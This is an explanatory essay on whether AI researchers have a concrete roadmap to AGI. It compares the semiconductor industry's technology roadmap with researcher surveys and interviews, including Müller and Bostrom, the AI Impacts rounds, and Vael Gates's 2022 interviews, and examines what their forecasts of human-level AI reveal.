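# Do machine-learning researchers have a concrete roadmap to artificial general intelligence?

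## What would count as a roadmap to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks. People who work on AI disagree about whether anyone knows how to build one. *Where is the AGI Roadmap?*, an essay written for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, takes the sceptical side and states that "there is currently no roadmap from narrow to general AI", where narrow AI means systems that do one kind of task well. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that his company does know how to build AGI. Forbes turned his statement into a headline in January 2025, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites it when describing how companies pitch to investors. Fortune reported in March 2025 that many researchers regard such claims from company leaders as marketing.

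Much of this disagreement comes from the word "roadmap", which can mean anything from an aspiration to a dated engineering schedule, and some comes from the word "AGI". Someone can also deny that a roadmap exists without believing that AGI is far off. The Metaculus essay argues that the site's forecasts for AGI are about right, because machine learning will bring technology companies very large research budgets and brain research will gradually reveal what general intelligence involves.

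### Disagreement about the destination

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) collect definitions of AGI used in the field. OpenAI publicly defined it in 2018 as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed that OpenAI will have achieved AGI once it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. François Chollet, who designs reasoning tests for AI, places AGI at the point where people can no longer devise tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI.

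Engineers would work on different things depending on which of these definitions they used. Under "most economically valuable work", they would list occupations and automate them, probably starting with high-wage work done on a screen. Under the profit test, a company might qualify with a few very lucrative products, or might fail with a system as able as any person because competitors had driven the price down. Pay is irrelevant to Chollet's test, and a laboratory pursuing it would study how a system copes with puzzles unlike anything in its training data.

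Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight senses of "general" in machine learning. A system might be general because it performs many tasks fixed in advance, or because people can train it for any task they like, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. Researchers therefore disagree, according to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, about what an AGI research agenda would look like. The Decoder, reporting on a survey of AI researchers, also notes that the field has no formal definition of AGI and no agreed tests for it.

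A single company can pick a definition of AGI and plan towards it, but rival groups that disagree about the final test can't agree on which steps lead there. One reply is that the field needs better definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a proposal to grade AI systems in levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, but they reject this remedy. In their view, AI research should pursue many specific goals by many routes, so a field without a common route to AGI would be healthy. That is a claim about what the field should want, and it doesn't settle whether a roadmap exists.

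People can also easily overestimate how many AI researchers think about AGI at all. The blogger nablatheta, in *My hobby*, describes walking around NeurIPS, a very large AI research conference, in late 2024 and asking 38 people what AGI stands for. Only 63% could say. The sample is tiny and haphazard (even with random sampling, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points), and a person can know the idea without the abbreviation. Still, it would be odd for the field to share a detailed roadmap to AGI when more than a third of the people asked didn't know what the abbreviation stood for.

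### Neural networks, language models and scaling

Most current discussion of a route to AGI starts from neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

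A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, write code or work through a task in steps, for instance by using people's ratings of its answers or problems whose solutions a program can check. ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models.

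Scaling means improving a model by training or running it with more computing power and data, without changing the basic method. It appeals to planners because prediction error has tended to fall smoothly as computing power and data grow, so a laboratory can estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. But this error measures how well a model predicts the next word, and no accepted formula converts it into a distance from AGI.

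### Four grades of plan

Plans for AGI can be sorted into four grades by how much they let an outsider check. The weakest is a bare goal, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition taken alone, which describes a system but not how to build it.

A belief that a known method will suffice is a little closer to a roadmap. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a paper about AI that does AI research. One professor expected AI to take over the work of AI researchers through "a humongous search" over the settings that govern how models train and run, given enough computing power, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. The professor named a method and a resource, but gave no intermediate results to look for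 and no way for an observer to tell if the search had stalled.

With an ordered list of problems, researchers at least know what to work on. Fifteen of the people whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished carrying out research from having ideas worth pursuing, and they often expected good ideas to be the harder part. That suggests first getting AI to write the code and run the experiments, then getting it to choose which experiments are worth running. Two interviewees said more specifically that the difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones, since producing many ideas is comparatively easy. But a list like this is better described as a research programme than a roadmap, because it doesn't explain how to solve the hard problem or why solving it would be enough to reach AGI.

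A full roadmap has ordered steps, a test for each step, the resources and dates, and an account of why the last step reaches the goal. One interviewee at a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable general models) offered part of one. The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time, and this researcher assumed that length was doubling about every four months. On that assumption, "you can put it on a calendar": perhaps five more doublings would bring AI to 40-hour tasks, which by simple arithmetic means the spring of 2027. This forecast includes a test and a date, but no account of what a laboratory must do to keep the doublings coming or why 40-hour tasks are close to AGI.

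A roadmap can be detailed without being shared. It is shared only if most of a field accepts it and uses it to divide the work. A lone scientist may publish a careful sequence of steps that nobody else follows, and a company may have a complete internal schedule that no outsider has seen. Such secrecy is plausible, since 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. So Altman could be right about OpenAI while the Metaculus essayist was right about the field.

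### What a shared roadmap looks like

The semiconductor industry had one. In November 1992 about 200 people from US companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, to agree on what chip manufacturing would need over the next 15 years. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the process from the inside, as staff of SEMATECH, a research consortium of the US government and chip companies. Eleven working groups drafted their parts in advance, then alternated between separate and joint sessions until they reached consensus or took the dispute to an open debate. Their targets included these:

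| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature on the chip (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Bits on a memory chip (DRAM) | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

Anyone with a chip and the right instruments could check whether the industry had met a target. The planners also split the processing cost among the stages of production, so that specialists in each stage had a budget to work within. Lithography (the printing of circuit patterns) got 35%, metal layers and etching got 25%, and so on down to 5% for measurement. SEMATECH later organised its own programmes around the roadmap, and the US government used it to help set funding priorities. Maintaining the roadmap cost roughly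 $1 million a year.

Several things made this possible, and AGI research lacks most of them. The planners confined themselves to one technology, mainstream CMOS silicon chips. They had a well-known trend to follow, Moore's Law, which in the 1994 update meant a fourfold rise in complexity every three years. Many experts doubted that this pace could last, but the committee kept it because nobody could get agreement on a slower one. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the law came to feel as certain as a physical law and gave firms a common picture of future systems. The planners also had evidence that the roadmap's most distant targets were achievable, because researchers had already built working transistors near the size scheduled for 2010. Finally, they had a trade association to bring the competing firms together.

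The roadmap did not contain a solution to every problem. In 1994 the lithography group expected the industry to eventually stop printing chips with light, but had no preferred replacement. Planners at workshops in 1987 and 1988 had listed X-rays as an option for 0.35-micrometre chips and had not foreseen that an existing ultraviolet method would work at that size. The industry chose that method only in 1994. These gaps seem to have done little damage, because identifying gaps was part of the roadmap's purpose. *PML Leadership Prominent Throughout Newly Released ITRS*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes manufacturers as using the roadmap to forecast gaps in their technology and possible solutions. The effort became international in 1998, with experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the US, and ran until 2015, according to the IEEE, the engineering society that hosts its successor.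 It would therefore be unfair to demand that a roadmap to AGI already include a solution to every problem it lists.

The comparison with chipmaking is limited because chipmakers wanted more of something they already made and could measure the increase. Spencer and Seidel, who favoured roadmaps for other sciences too, concede that scientists in basic research consider their work too unpredictable for a roadmap. Whether AGI could have one therefore depends on whether the remaining work is mostly engineering or mostly discovery. Field and colleagues found a split on nearly this question, with staff of frontier laboratories tending to expect incremental improvements to be enough and academics more often seeing obstacles that require new concepts.

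### What surveys have asked instead

Asking researchers is the direct way to learn whether they have a plan, but a handful of searches in October 2026 found no survey that does so, though they could easily have missed a small poll. Existing surveys cover three related questions: when AGI will come, which methods will contribute to it, and whether current methods are enough.

Researchers have been asked when human-level AI will arrive for more than fifty years. In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years away "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" was, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online edition of a report by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom on a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts (2022), a research group, put a similar question to machine-learning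 researchers about what it calls high-level machine intelligence. But respondents can give a date without having a plan. They can extend a trend line, as the researcher with the calendar did, or go by how fast things have moved lately. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the answers also shift a good deal with the wording of the question. Respondents who took their dates from a detailed schedule would have less reason to change them when the question was reworded.

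Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most. The answers name approaches but not the order to pursue them in or how much of each is needed, and two people who choose the same approaches may agree on nothing else.

Researchers' views on whether current methods are enough to reach AGI don't show whether they have a plan, though that question sounds closest to the point. In the survey that The Decoder covered, about three quarters of respondents thought current methods were unlikely to succeed, but some of them may have a detailed programme for a different method. Respondents who think current methods are enough may have nothing more than confidence in scaling.

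Field and colleagues came closest to asking researchers directly whether they have a roadmap. Their interviewers explored how clear the path is to AI that contributes meaningfully to building frontier models, which is a narrower target than AGI. They also explored whether that path is continuous or still requires what one participant called a "quantum leap". Current staff at frontier laboratories mostly clustered at the "clear path" end of the scale, academics were spread along it, and former laboratory staff were mixed. Field and colleagues sorted the answers with help from the AI model Claude and present them on a chart without counts. They invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed are not a random sample.

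The split between companies and universities, if it is real, has more than one possible explanation. Laboratory staff said they had seen the obstacles of two and four years ago overcome, which would be a good reason for confidence. But they also said that strong believers often move to the laboratories from universities, and more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies dependent on investors gain by exaggerating. Twenty-five interviews are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers who call the path clear also don't necessarily have a plan, since they may be relying on a trend and never have written down the steps.

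## Surveys that asked when human-level AI will arrive

The dates that many researchers give for human-level AI can show signs of a shared schedule, which one person's date can't. If respondents were working from the same schedule, their dates should change little when the question is reworded, and their dates for closely related milestones should be consistent. AI Impacts has collected dates from thousands of researchers since 2016 and has varied its questions enough to test this. Müller and Bostrom's smaller survey of 2012–13 is useful for a different reason, because they asked about methods before they asked about dates.

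### Müller and Bostrom's question about methods

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports 170 responses from four groups of people:

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
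| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The sample is unrepresentative of the field. About two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences run or hosted by one or both of the survey's organisers. The largest group thought AI research should aim directly at general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom describe as a minority position at the time.

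The dates refer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Müller and Bostrom defined as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because respondents might associate them with particular camps. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% chance and 28 did for the 90% chance, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Counting the 28 as very late dates would probably push the median for a 90% chance past 2075.

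Before any of this, respondents saw a list of 17 options and ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom put this question first to make people think about what reaching HLMI would involve before they named a year. The leading answers were:

| Option | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine abilities such as memory and reasoning in one system) | 42.0% |
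| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| AI that learns through a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |

Respondents could select as many options as they liked, so nearly all of them could have selected the same two or three if they had a common route in mind, but no option reached 50%. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's language models, each ranked below cognitive science in 2012–13.

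Nearly a third of respondents expected a major contribution from methods that nobody had yet thought of. They may also have selected familiar approaches, so they weren't necessarily pessimistic about everything then in use. But they couldn't have had a complete roadmap, since nobody can schedule work on an unknown method. The other two thirds named approaches, but that doesn't mean they had a roadmap either.

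A further 17.8%, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven people ticked "never" when asked when HLMI would become 50% likely, so at least 23 ruled out every method without also ticking "never". Some may have skipped the question about dates, and others may have meant that no single method would be enough. Either way, these answers are too imprecise to treat as outlines of a plan.

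Müller and Bostrom also checked whether people who favoured particular approaches gave different dates. They had expected, for instance, that people who considered a body crucial might predict a later arrival, but found no relevant correlation. If respondents had based their dates on plans, different plans should usually have produced different dates, because building robots and waiting for faster chips involve different delays. The missing correlation is only modest evidence that they didn't, because a survey with 170 respondents and 17 options can easily miss a real but moderate correlation. Müller and Bostrom also call the list of options eclectic and attach little importance to the particular choices on it.

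In an older poll, the organisers of AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, asked when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of the 89 who answered, five said that we already did, 19 said that we never would, and the largest group, 26 people, chose "within the next 100 years or more". Müller and Bostrom obtained these unpublished results and printed them with their own. Someone who thinks AI must wait for brain science could use such answers to make a rough schedule, but the respondents disagreed about whether the wait would be ten years, a hundred or forever.

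### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. The early rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round expanded to six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 in 2022.

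AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 round was larger. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

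| Round | Venues | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 | after 2121 | over 60 years |
| 2022 | 2 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 6 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 6 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and press reports still use that figure. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning later moved it by a year.)

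AI Impacts defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. It required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while Müller and Bostrom required only that machines do most professions as well as a typical person. Because the definitions differ, the gap between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and AI Impacts' 2061 doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016.

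Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. The AI Impacts series hasn't followed that pattern. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in 2024, so they were reacting to something. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. Adding venues doesn't seem to explain it, since Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

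But the dates didn't move as one would expect if respondents had been ticking off steps on a list. The 2022 and 2023 surveys included 32 identical questions about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Over the same year, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. This is partly because most of the narrow tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move. The tasks may also not be the ones that matter most for HLMI. Still, respondents seem to have changed their minds much more about when HLMI and full automation would arrive than about any of the narrower milestones AI Impacts asked about.

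### How individual answers become one year

AI Impacts calculates the 2047 result from three points per respondent, so it need not match any individual's answer. Half of the respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimate how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing).

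Three points aren't enough to give a probability for every year, so the analysts fit a smooth curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with two adjustable values, shape and scale. The fitted curve, Fᵢ(t), is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving within t years. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so a respondent who suspects that HLMI will never arrive can only be represented by a curve that rises very slowly.

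Next the analysts average the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

This average weights both framings equally. The published date is the year F(t) reaches 50%. Müller and Bostrom used a simpler method, taking the median of the respondents' 50% years.

When respondents disagree widely, averaging their probability curves can produce a date that none of them would forecast. Suppose half are nearly certain that HLMI will arrive by 2035, and the other half that it won't arrive before 2150. The average curve climbs to about 50% by 2035 and then stays almost flat for more than a century, so tiny differences in confidence determine when it crosses 50%. The actual respondents aren't divided into two such camps, but Grace and colleagues stress that their answers were widely spread. The larger sample in 2023 made the average more precise but didn't reduce the disagreement between individuals.

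AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a single median year. It pools the questions on tasks and occupations and suggests saying that experts give a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range summarizes what the respondents know better than a single year does, but it is useless as a schedule because it spans 55 years and still leaves a 40% chance that the date falls outside it.

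AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of the two framings and gave both groups the same definition of the milestone. In 2023, people who named years for HLMI put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between them. The horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years offered to the second group may have suggested a slower pace to people who had no firm date in mind. A few respondents may have had one, but if most had been relying on the same dated schedule, changing the form of the question would not have doubled the estimated wait.

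Unstable dates are stronger evidence against a timetable than against a list of steps. A person can know the necessary steps and their order but have very little idea how long each will take. Müller and Bostrom's respondents might have been in this position with brain science.

### Two similar milestones, 56 years apart

AI Impacts uses "full automation of labour" to mean the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2024 round, the 50% date for this was 2098, compared with 2042 for HLMI. The two definitions are worded similarly. Both exclude aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and in both cases AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two milestones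 should arrive at about the same time.

Commentators have found the result baffling. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect people to build machines that are better at everything and then leave them unused for generations. Probably few respondents hold that view, because each answered only one of the two questions. AI Impacts explains that it asked some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour. In 2023 it received 1,714 answers to the first question and 774 to the second. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap that has appeared in every round.

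Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. To the extent that both questions describe the same event, they regard the gap as a framing effect. They also list differences between the questions that might contribute to it. Some of these differences could produce the gap even if respondents have a plan.

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who didn't see that instruction may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. But this would delay the 50% point by several decades only if they thought such a disruption very likely, and the missing instruction is weak evidence that they did.

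The people asked about occupations also had to estimate first when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases could easily make full automation seem further off. This explanation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that respondents were working from a plan. Anyone who had already worked out a route to machines that can do everything would have considered the hard cases, so a reminder of them shouldn't change the date by decades.

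Another possibility is that "tasks" made people think of computer work and "occupations" made them think of manual work. A researcher with a fairly definite plan for intellectual work but none for robots would then reasonably give an earlier date for tasks. Some of the survey's answers count against this reading. When respondents named occupations likely to be among the last to be automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, management and the arts (including media and sport) came next. Healthcare involves plenty of physical work, but these mostly aren't the answers of people who see manual work as the main obstacle.

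Finally, respondents may have answered about the actual replacement of workers, although the question told them not to. Grace and colleagues consider this possible, based on their experience testing the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives this explanation a little outside support, because it describes the full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If analysts writing a report about forecasts can read the definition this way, a researcher filling in a questionnaire in about 15 minutes could too. Such respondents may understand the technology but expect laws, habits and investment to take half a century to catch up.

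In the 2023 answers, the two milestones were only ten years apart at the 10% level (2027 and 2037), but 69 years apart at the 50% level. So the two groups gave fairly similar answers about how early full automation might come, and differed mainly over how late it might come. That fits the explanation that the occupation questions bring more obstacles and delays to mind. It fits less well with the idea that one group was thinking of an entirely different technology.

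The definitions could explain some of the gap, particularly if many respondents estimated when the technology would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, but nobody has measured how much they explain. The rest of the gap is hard to reconcile with the dates coming from a shared plan, because such a plan would have to settle whether "everything" includes surgery and which abilities come last. The difference between 17 and 34 years is clearer evidence against a shared plan because the definition of the milestone stayed the same.

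### Questions about causes, effort and disagreement

Some other items in the 2023 questionnaire bear on the route to human-level AI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that only half as much of a given input had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much slower AI progress would have been. They covered five inputs:

- the work of researchers
- the fall in the cost of computing
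- the effort spent on enlarging training datasets
- funding
- progress in algorithms

Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. The differences between inputs were fairly small, and individual answers ranged widely for every input. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing drives most of the progress.

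The answers show that researchers disagreed about what had caused the previous ten years of progress, which would make it hard for them to agree on how to produce the next decade's. They don't show that respondents rejected scaling as a roadmap, because the question covered only those ten years. A person could believe that all five inputs mattered then and that computing power alone will be enough from now on. Suspiciously many answers were exactly 0% or 100%, so some respondents had probably misunderstood the question.

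The 2023 survey also included forecasts for 39 separate tasks, which look a little like the tests in a roadmap. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. On average, respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12 years, to research and write one in 19, and to reach HLMI in 24. These forecasts are specific enough for an outsider to check, but they are separate guesses. They don't describe how a laboratory would get from replicating papers to writing them, or from there to every other kind of work.

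Respondents may instead have been extrapolating from the progress they had seen. Most said that their area of AI had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so for many the second half was roughly the period since 2021, which is a short period to base a forecast of decades on.

The survey asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace (2025) reports in *FAQ* that 10.3% chose the top answer, which described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. The figure is evidence that few respondents specialise in the consequences of advanced AI. It does not show how many had thought seriously about how to build it, because a researcher could have spent years on either question while ignoring the other.

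In another question, 671 respondents said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". They might still have agreed about methods, but researchers who shared a plan with dates would have reported less disagreement.

### Who answered, and when

The most common objection to these surveys is that most of the people invited did not respond. Grace, who has led all four rounds, replied to it in October 2025, before the latest results came out. She cited Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, the response rate was good in 2023 (15%) and ordinary in 2024 (10%).

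A survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a biased sample if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. In a forum discussion of the 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano gave a hypothetical example about the risk of catastrophe. If people who were worried about AI were three times as likely to respond as others, an opinion held by 40% of the sample would be held by only about 20% of the field. A bias that large in the timing forecasts could move the aggregate date by years.

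Grace gives several reasons to expect a smaller one. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also points out that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This is good support for the survey's results about risk, but it doesn't necessarily support its dates. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other participants. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier year.

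This kind of bias is a bigger problem for estimating when AI will arrive than for judging whether respondents have a plan. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to questions about either tasks or occupations, and to one of two ways of asking for a date. An unusual sample could shift all the dates, but it couldn't by itself make one random group's dates so much later than another's. At most, the people who didn't respond might have given more consistent answers.

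That is a serious possibility for some of the missing people. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers acknowledge that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because these companies have published less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to invite. This matters because if anyone has a worked-out schedule for AGI, it is likely to be someone at a company that is trying to build it and has stopped publishing its methods. Laboratory staff also seem to think differently from other researchers. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical than laboratory staff that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities. More answers from the laboratories might well have made the forecast dates earlier and more consistent with one another. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about the publishing research community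 than about the handful of companies that claim to know how to build AGI.

The latest answers were also more than 18 months old on publication, and several generations of models have appeared since respondents gave them. A poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026 gives a hint of how far opinion may have moved. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Most of the difference from AI Impacts' 2042 may come from the definition. Cybernews asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. That definition leaves out physical work and cost, and it doesn't require the system to beat people at everything. The sample is also small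 and drawn differently, so the poll can't be used to calculate what AI Impacts' respondents would say today.

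## Interviews with 97 researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Unlike respondents to the AI Impacts questionnaires, they could explain their answers, and some talked at length about what AGI would require. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, advertised a talk on the interviews as a study of how researchers see the benefits and risks of their work. Much of the conversation was about the dangers of advanced AI, and Gates wasn't trying to find out whether the researchers had a plan for reaching AGI.

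### How Gates chose the researchers and asked about AGI

According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The people who accepted were a less random sample than those invited. Gates emailed strangers, offered them money, and recalls that usually fewer than 5% replied, which favoured sociable people with time to spare. The email didn't mention AI safety, so probably few people replied because of an interest in it. Most interviewees were academics, and many were early in their careers, including 38 PhD students. Only 21 worked purely in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about the frontier laboratories.

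Gates introduced AGI with a short speech about a system with the mental abilities to replace people in all current jobs, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist. Gates mentioned AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If money, talent and improvements in algorithms and hardware kept coming, Gates said, these methods might scale up to very general systems, or researchers might hit a limit and need a new paradigm. Gates then asked whether AGI would ever happen, "regardless of how we get there", and if so when.

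With that wording, an interviewee could answer fully without having any opinion about the route to AGI. Interviewees discussed the route only when they explained their answers or when Gates happened to ask a follow-up question.

### The answers

At some point in the conversation 73 of the 97 (75%) said that AGI would come eventually. Another 21 (22%) said only that it never would, and three said neither. The 73 who expected AGI gave these dates:

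| Time until AGI | Share of the 73 |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 years | 32% |
| 50 to 200 years | 40% |
| More than 200 years | 18% |
| Very uncertain, with a wide range | 28% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer. Only 23 of the 97 gave any answer that put AGI within 50 years. The chip industry's roadmap covered 15 years, and people who think AGI is at least a century away are unlikely to have a schedule like that, though they might have an ordered list of problems.

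The most common reason researchers gave for saying "never" was that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress in AI, as it stood in early 2022. Of all the published totals, this one is the most directly relevant to whether researchers have a roadmap. But Gates had asked about AGI by any method, including one that would need a new paradigm, so doubts about current progress only partly answer the question. The fact that these researchers didn't see a path is also weak evidence that none exists.

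Thirty researchers said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Two of the nine said within 50 years, three said between 50 and 200 years, and four said more than 200 years. The analysts checked four of these conversations and found that the estimate came after the "never", so these people may have changed their minds while talking. The analysts also had the impression, which they offer only as an anecdote, that people who had not thought about AGI before revised their estimates more readily.

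### What individual researchers said about the route

Gates got permission from 83 interviewees to share anonymised transcripts. The few described here illustrate the kinds of answers people gave, but can't show how common each kind was.

One of them, *Interview with cvgig* (2022), records a conversation with a computational neuroscientist who thought AGI very unlikely with existing approaches. The neuroscientist expected it to take many large advances, any of which could fail and limit what the technology could do. When Gates asked what sort of advances, the neuroscientist first named neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose circuits themselves work like a neural network and can therefore keep learning on little energy. The neuroscientist also expected general intelligence to require an embodied agent, one that perceives and learns at the same time.

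The neuroscientist thought that understanding what neural networks are doing was more fundamental than either. A slight change to an image can make a network give a bizarre answer, which doesn't happen with human vision, so the network may not be recognising objects the way its designers suppose. The neuroscientist blamed the field's incentives for this lack of understanding. Companies pay for small gains over their competitors, and most conference papers report that a new system beats an old one without examining how the new one works. This produces steady improvement until progress stalls, and then researchers need the understanding they neglected.

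This is a thoughtful list of problems, with a reason for putting one of them first, but it falls well short of a roadmap. The neuroscientist gave no test for whether each problem had been solved and no argument that solving them all would be enough for AGI. The neuroscientist said AGI was more than 50 years away, but couldn't say whether it was a hundred or a thousand.

In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor in Toronto, said that if he were trying his hardest to build AGI, he would be recruiting hundreds of researchers or joining a larger organisation, and running massive experiments all day, every day, instead of working on his own speciality. He stayed in his niche because he enjoyed developing ideas with a few people, and called the choice "almost a lifestyle issue". So a researcher can have a definite opinion about how to pursue AGI but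 work on something else, and anyone who judged the field's ideas about AGI from its published papers would miss that opinion.

Duvenaud's forecast also had stages. He guessed that in five or ten years, expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well. The profits from replacing office workers would then push down the cost of running such systems. After another five or ten years, the computing power devoted to them would be comparable to that of the 10,000 most influential human brains, and everything would change quickly. When Gates repeated the dates, Duvenaud said they were the most likely ones and that it would probably take 10 or 20 years longer.

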